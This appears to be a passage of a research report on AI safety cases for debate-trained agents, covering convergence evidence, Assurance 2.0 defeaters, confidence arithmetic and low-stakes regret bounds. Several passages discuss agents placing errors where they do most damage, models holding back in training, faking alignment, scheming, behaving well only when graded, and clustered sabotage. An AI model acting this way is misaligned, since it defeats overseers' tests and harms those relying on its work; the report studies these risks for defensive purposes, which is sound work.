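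Another problem would remain even at equilibrium. Learning theory usually allows a small share of errors and treats them as random. If an agent gives 10,000 answers with an error rate of 1%, 100 are wrong, and random errors would mostly fall on questions of little importance. An agent that could choose its errors might make all 100 where they would do the most damage. One remedy is to average over many outputs so that no single answer decides the outcome. This suits research that can tolerate a few bad results, but UK AISI says it isn't a complete solution where a single dishonest answer could be dangerous.

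### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute comes from people having different systems in mind. According to *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi complained that AI had become too important to society for slapdash methods. If an optimiser fails in one run out of 20, a company wastes about 5% of its computing budget, and waiting for a theorem would be silly. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for an agent that helps to decide whether its successor is safe. Despite their different methods, Pachocki and Dalrymple both think that current testing falls short for much more capable systems. Pachocki would slow down until the tests improve, but Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that tests can ever improve enough without a world model.

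Worst cases matter more when something is searching for them. A theory of typical matrices is enough for users of Gaussian elimination, because nothing is searching for matrices that make it fail. In debate, a theory of typical behaviour could explain why the reward settled without putting a bound on what a debater that searches for weak spots might do.

The need to explain how training works depends on who controls the evidence. If a trusted program verifies every output, as Dalrymple and colleagues want, the developer doesn't have to know how training produced it. LeCun could do without an explanation because anyone can measure how well an image classifier works. Debate training has neither safeguard, so it most needs an explanation, but it is also the method researchers are least able to explain.

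### Cheaper proofs

Omohundro wrote that experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. The expectation about mathematics has come true. The computer-checked disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026 was far beyond the level of an ordinary PhD.

In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. Writing the proofs took a great deal of human work, but AI can now do that work much faster, which should directly benefit some safety applications. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) suggests a formally verified firewall as an early goal. The debate sketch assumes a sealed-off datacentre, so tools like this could strengthen its claim that the agent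 can't do unacceptable damage, but not its claim that training has reached an equilibrium.

Proof checkers verify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but the assumptions are the weak point of most theorems about training. For example, a checked proof of the descent lemma wouldn't show that a particular network's curvature stays low enough for the step size, and in the edge-of-stability experiments the curvature didn't. A proof checker might well have caught the error in the first version of the debate theorem, but it can't establish whether two trained debaters are close enough to equilibrium for the corrected theorem to apply.

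In the earlier example, a 1% doubt about a safety argument raised the estimated failure rate from one in a billion to about one in 100,000. Suppose a fifth of that doubt concerns mistakes in the proof and the rest concerns its assumptions. A perfect proof checker would then lower the estimate only to about one in 125,000.

Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mostly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. An outsider will also need a reason to believe that the proof is about the system in use. That is especially hard to provide for the agent in the debate sketch, whose parameters keep changing during deployment.

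Proofs that are easy to produce could still help with convergence indirectly. Researchers could ask for many versions of a theorem and keep the ones whose assumptions they can measure during a run. AI can also search for a certificate for a particular system, which is a mathematical object that a small trusted program can check. Ammann's programme is pursuing this for neural networks that control machines, where engineers can define a stable power grid, for example. For debate, someone would first have to define honesty formally, which UK AISI lists as an open problem.

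## What a safety case should show when it relies on convergence

Nobody can yet define honesty formally, so a developer who trains an agent by debate has to argue from evidence of mixed quality, and a reviewer has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. Safety engineers have methods for this, and they agree fairly well on how to handle doubts about a safety case, but much less on whether to quantify those doubts.

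### Handling defeaters

The safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, one of the most detailed methods. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), ties confidence in a case to the number and severity of the defeaters its developers have dealt with. Their later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), sets a demanding standard for when to stop, requiring reviewers to be confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

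*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries out the method on a safety case about cyberattacks and sorts defeaters, or reasons to doubt an argument, into three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence itself is sound.

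Suppose a developer cites flat reward as evidence that debate training has converged. If the reward starts climbing again a week later, that rebuts the claim. If an engineer restarted the run six times and plotted only the last attempt, that undermines the evidence. If the reward went flat because the learning signal vanished, that undercuts the inference from flat reward to convergence. Most problems with convergence claims are of this last kind, called undercutting defeaters, because the curves are usually accurate.

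Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The debate sketch has at least one open defeater, the local minimum that Buhl and colleagues can't rule out, so the whole case is unsupported by this rule.

A developer may also accept a defeater as a residual doubt, but only after showing that the risk is small. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of questions that an automatic code checker couldn't settle and a person had to review. It may be acceptable to have ten of these but not a hundred. A developer can't accept a doubt that is serious by itself. The local minimum is probably such a doubt, since an agent stuck at a bad equilibrium could be dishonest in a large share of its answers.

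Assurance 2.0 also requires developers to state what they measured separately from what they conclude. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with the US Army Air Force's efforts to decide where to armour its planes in the Second World War. Planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were fewer holes, even though the fuselage seemed to need it most, because planes with heavy engine damage hadn't come back.

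The loss curve of a finished model has survivorship bias because it leaves out the branches that the engineers discarded. A developer can fairly use it to claim that the released model's loss settled, but needs to include the other runs to claim that the training method settles.

### What numbers can add

Many practitioners distrust numerical confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 of them, of whom 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods and one had a positive opinion. One reason is that a more thorough case, with more components written out, gets a lower score. In the paper's own calculation, a small part of the cyberattack case has seven components that all have to hold, so the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole.

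The simplest alternative is to count resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation that puts their number next to the total. The sketch lists three defeaters for the claim that debate training has found the global equilibrium (C3.3), and has a reasonable answer to one, the worry that the model might deliberately manipulate its own training. Buhl and colleagues answer it by assuming that the agent isn't capable enough to do so. The score is therefore 1|3. A developer could raise it to 2|4 by adding a trivial defeater and resolving it, and the count doesn't include the sketch's empty evidence boxes.

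*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also tries getting estimates from a language model. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini played experts such as economists and policy analysts, and revised their estimates over several rounds. They put most of the defeaters in the cyberattack case at 62–73% likely to hold, and the results hardly changed when the team repeated the procedure. This consistency is only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because fifty copies of one model probably share the same mistakes.

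In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying the confidence in all the components as a general method. The right formula depends on how the subclaims are related. In their reworked cyberattack example, the company has to detect a new kind of attack, then revise its safety case, then take the system offline. Each step presupposes the one before, so multiplying is correct there, and confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% give an overall confidence of 22%.

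The convergence claims in the debate sketch form a similar chain. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that an efficient equilibrium exists (C3.1), 90% confident that training has reached a local one (C3.2) and 50% confident that the local one is approximately the global one (C3.3), each on the assumption that the earlier claims hold. The reviewer should then be 43% confident that all three hold. Averaging the three figures would give 78% and obscure the low confidence in C3.3.

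Numbers also help in comparing kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that training has found the global equilibrium. A flat reward curve is nearly as likely when training is stuck somewhere else. If the probability of a flat curve is 95% at the global equilibrium and 90% elsewhere, seeing one raises the reviewer's confidence to only 51%.

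A better test is to freeze the prover and train a new estimator against it. The test is passed if the new estimator finds no improvement. If that happens 95% of the time at the global equilibrium and 50% of the time elsewhere, a pass raises confidence that training reached the global equilibrium from 50% to 66%. The pass rate elsewhere is a guess, but it could easily be that high, since weak adversaries made three of the KataGo defenders look safer than they were.

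Running the same test again adds little evidence, because a search that got stuck once may well get stuck again. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second piece of evidence helps most when it would be surprising if the claim were false, even given the first piece. After a program has passed many tests, another pass would be unsurprising even if the claim were false, so the developer should look for a different kind of evidence, such as a mathematical analysis of the code.

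### The safety-engineering critique

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and the final tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

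A proper safety case starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. It first lists the hazards, estimates how likely and severe each one is, and records what the developer did about it. Without this work, a safety case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

Feakins and colleagues also answer two objections from AI researchers. Ryan Greenblatt argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues complained that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both objections fit the AI version of safety cases better than the original, in which developers collect evidence about risks from start to finish and keep reassessing after release.

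The critique applies only partly to the debate sketch, because the sketch's argument centres on training, which continues during deployment. But the sketch treats training as either having reached an equilibrium or not. It doesn't require a history of restarts, changed settings and rejected checkpoints, which a reviewer needs to judge whether the final run is a fair sample.

British safety regulation also requires companies to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. If the same rule applied to debate, a flat reward curve wouldn't be enough reason for a developer to stop looking for better strategies when it could easily afford another search and the agent could do serious damage.

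Feakins and colleagues give their own example of a safety argument, which covers dangerous weapons knowledge and models that only pretend to be aligned. For each hazard, it lists controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. They also mention research in which OpenAI and Apollo Research cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. The reduction is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because the rate comes from tests and a scheming model may behave differently outside them. Better records would show a reviewer how the developer got to the final model, but they wouldn't fill the gap at C3.3.

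### Making errors affordable

A developer can also lower the burden of proof by giving the agent less opportunity to do harm. The agent in the sketch works in a sealed datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. Throughout, the developer uses debates to judge the agent's answers and actions, and keeps retraining it on the results.

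Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. They express the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, as

$$\text{regret}=O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\,\varepsilon' T\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss one decision can cause (unrelated to the $\rho$ in the debate theorem), $k$ is the number of decisions between updates, $T$ is the total number of decisions, and $\varepsilon'$ is the error rate at the equilibrium. The $O$ means the formula leaves out a constant factor, which the following example sets to 1.

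Suppose a bad decision costs at most £100, the developer retrains after every ten decisions, and the error rate is 1%. Over 10,000 decisions, the first term (the loss from adapting to new situations) is £100,000 and the second is £10,000, or £11 per decision in total. Over a million decisions, both terms are £1 million, and the loss per decision falls to £2. As retraining continues, it keeps falling towards £1, because the first term adds less and less per decision while the second always adds £1, the error rate times the cost of an error.

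If the agent earns the company more than that per decision, the errors are affordable. The developer still needs evidence of convergence, but it can be much rougher. If training got stuck at an equilibrium with a 20% error rate, the second term over a million decisions would be £20 million instead of £1 million. That would be expensive, but the company could survive it and change the training.

The reasoning fails when one error can be catastrophic. An agent with a 1% error rate will almost certainly make a mistake in 10,000 decisions. To keep the chance of any mistake over those decisions below 1%, the error rate would have to be about one in a million. Retraining after the catastrophe would be too late. Buhl and colleagues accept that two of their key claims no longer hold in this case: that errors stay rare during deployment and that the agent can't do unacceptable damage.

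The sketch argues that its own setting is on the safe side because sabotage would take many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions on a project, each has a 0.1% chance of being bad, and successful sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 999 projects and badly throughout the thousandth has the same average error rate, and it sabotages one project in a thousand. So in addition to a low error rate, the developer needs a reason to think that the errors won't cluster, or that retraining within the project would catch them.

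For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest having the agent propose many candidate actions and training on those before it carries any out. They expect this to solve only part of the problem. They also think some very important work, including research on aligning later systems, might be low-stakes if the precautions are good enough.

### Whether imperfect arguments add up

Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. This can work if each argument would be enough by itself, but it doesn't work for the sketch's four key claims, which must all be true for the case to hold. If each has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 66%.

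Suppose there are two complete arguments that an agent is safe, one from debate training and one from tests that tempt it to misbehave, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, in which case the second argument doesn't reduce the risk.

Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw, such as an agent that behaves well whenever it believes someone is grading it. If each argument still has a 10% chance of being wrong overall, its chance of failing for other reasons is about 5.3%. The chance that both are wrong is then also about 5.3%. A third argument with the same weakness would lower the chance that all of them are wrong to 5.01%, and adding more could not lower it below 5%.

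Bloomfield and Rushby work through a similar calculation for software. If testing leaves a 5% doubt about a claim and an analysis of the code leaves 10%, together they leave 0.5%, provided they are independent. By their method, a reviewer who is only 90% sure that the two are independent and sufficient should reduce the overall confidence from 99.5% to 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This seems too harsh if independence is the only thing in doubt, because the tests still support the claim when independence fails. Their formula for evidence that overlaps completely would leave the confidence at 95%.

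Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask how much the main alignment techniques have in common. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten would fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. (Even a 1% chance of one flaw that defeats all ten would raise the one-in-ten-billion figure to about 1%.) They then rate seven techniques against seven general ways of failing, such as collusion between AI systems or a sudden jump in ability.

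Alignment techniques share many failure modes. Debate and ordinary training on human feedback each have five, four of them in common. The most widespread is that a system may generalise dangerously from its alignment training, which affects every technique except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is rough in places. For example, they describe one technique, iterated amplification, as prone to deception and collusion in the text but not in the table.

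They recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering, which finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Each method seems to cover most of the other's weaknesses. They rate debate as safe from models that pretend to be aligned, because theorems show that honest strategies win. But those theorems assume that both sides play well. A model that pretends during training might prevent debate from reaching that level of play, and debate would then lose the safety advantage that makes the combination attractive.

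### Evidence for the two convergence claims

The table applies this to the claims that training has settled (C3.2) and that it has done so at the right equilibrium (C3.3). The premises are those of the argument from successful runs. "Published" means somebody has proposed this kind of evidence, and "inference" means the entry only follows from what happened in earlier training runs.

| Evidence | Premise it supports | Defeater that survives | Stakes its proponents accept | Basis |
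|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward curve and sensible outputs | None of the five by itself; it shows that this run's reward settled (C3.2) | The learning signal vanished, or the model is holding back | Low, together with other evidence | Published by Buhl and colleagues |
| Repeated seeds | There are enough runs (C3.2 and C3.3) | All the runs share a flaw, such as a biased judge | Aviation, for models that stay frozen; for debate, probably low | Published for aviation; inference for debate |
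| All runs disclosed | The known runs are a fair sample (C3.2 and C3.3) | The next model differs from earlier ones | Any, as a minimum | Inference, close to the lifelong records that Feakins and colleagues want |
| New estimator trained against a frozen prover | What settled is an equilibrium, and the model isn't shaping the evidence (C3.3) | The new estimator got stuck or held back too | Low | Published by Buhl and colleagues; the link to the first premise is inference |
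| Theory that predicted the results in advance | The next run resembles earlier ones (mostly C3.2) | Rare failures, or a theory that predicts reward and not honesty | No stated level; probably low for now | Published as a research aim; inference for debate |
| Proof with checked assumptions | What settled is what the claim is about (C3.3, if the proof covers the real training method) | An assumption fails in the real system | High | Published as a general demand by Dalrymple and colleagues; inference for C3.3 |

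For C3.2, a reviewer should ask for more than the reward curve. The developer can report how often all the answers in a group got the same score, which would show whether the model still had anything to learn from. The developer can also change the learning rate or the mix of questions and continue training for a while. If the reward starts to climb again, the plateau came from the settings.

C3.3 is the weakest claim, and testing it could change the verdict most. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests starting with the defeaters that are most likely to hold and easiest to investigate. If the experience with Go adversaries carries over, training a new estimator takes much less compute than retraining the whole system.

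Before running such a test, the developer should fix how much computing power and how many starting points the new estimator gets, and how large a gain counts as a failure. Otherwise the developer can too easily stop at the first search that finds nothing. At least one search should use a different method, such as comparing the prover with the best of many answers from a trusted model, because two different methods are less likely to get stuck in the same place.

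Outsiders should run some of these tests, because people who build a safety case want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares them to a defence lawyer, who needs a prosecutor on the other side. The paper mentions an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. One of the reviewers attributed this partly to lacking a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

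If the agent passes, a reviewer could reasonably accept it for work where errors cost a few hundred pounds and the company can undo them. The same results wouldn't be enough for an agent that could cause a catastrophe with one answer. Of the kinds of evidence in the table, none that we have today would be enough. The only kind that its own proponents accept at those stakes is a proof, and nobody has one for debate training.

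Passing once isn't enough for an agent that keeps learning, because each update can move it away from the equilibrium the developer tested. The developer would have to repeat the search regularly and take the agent out of service if a new estimator gains more than the agreed limit.
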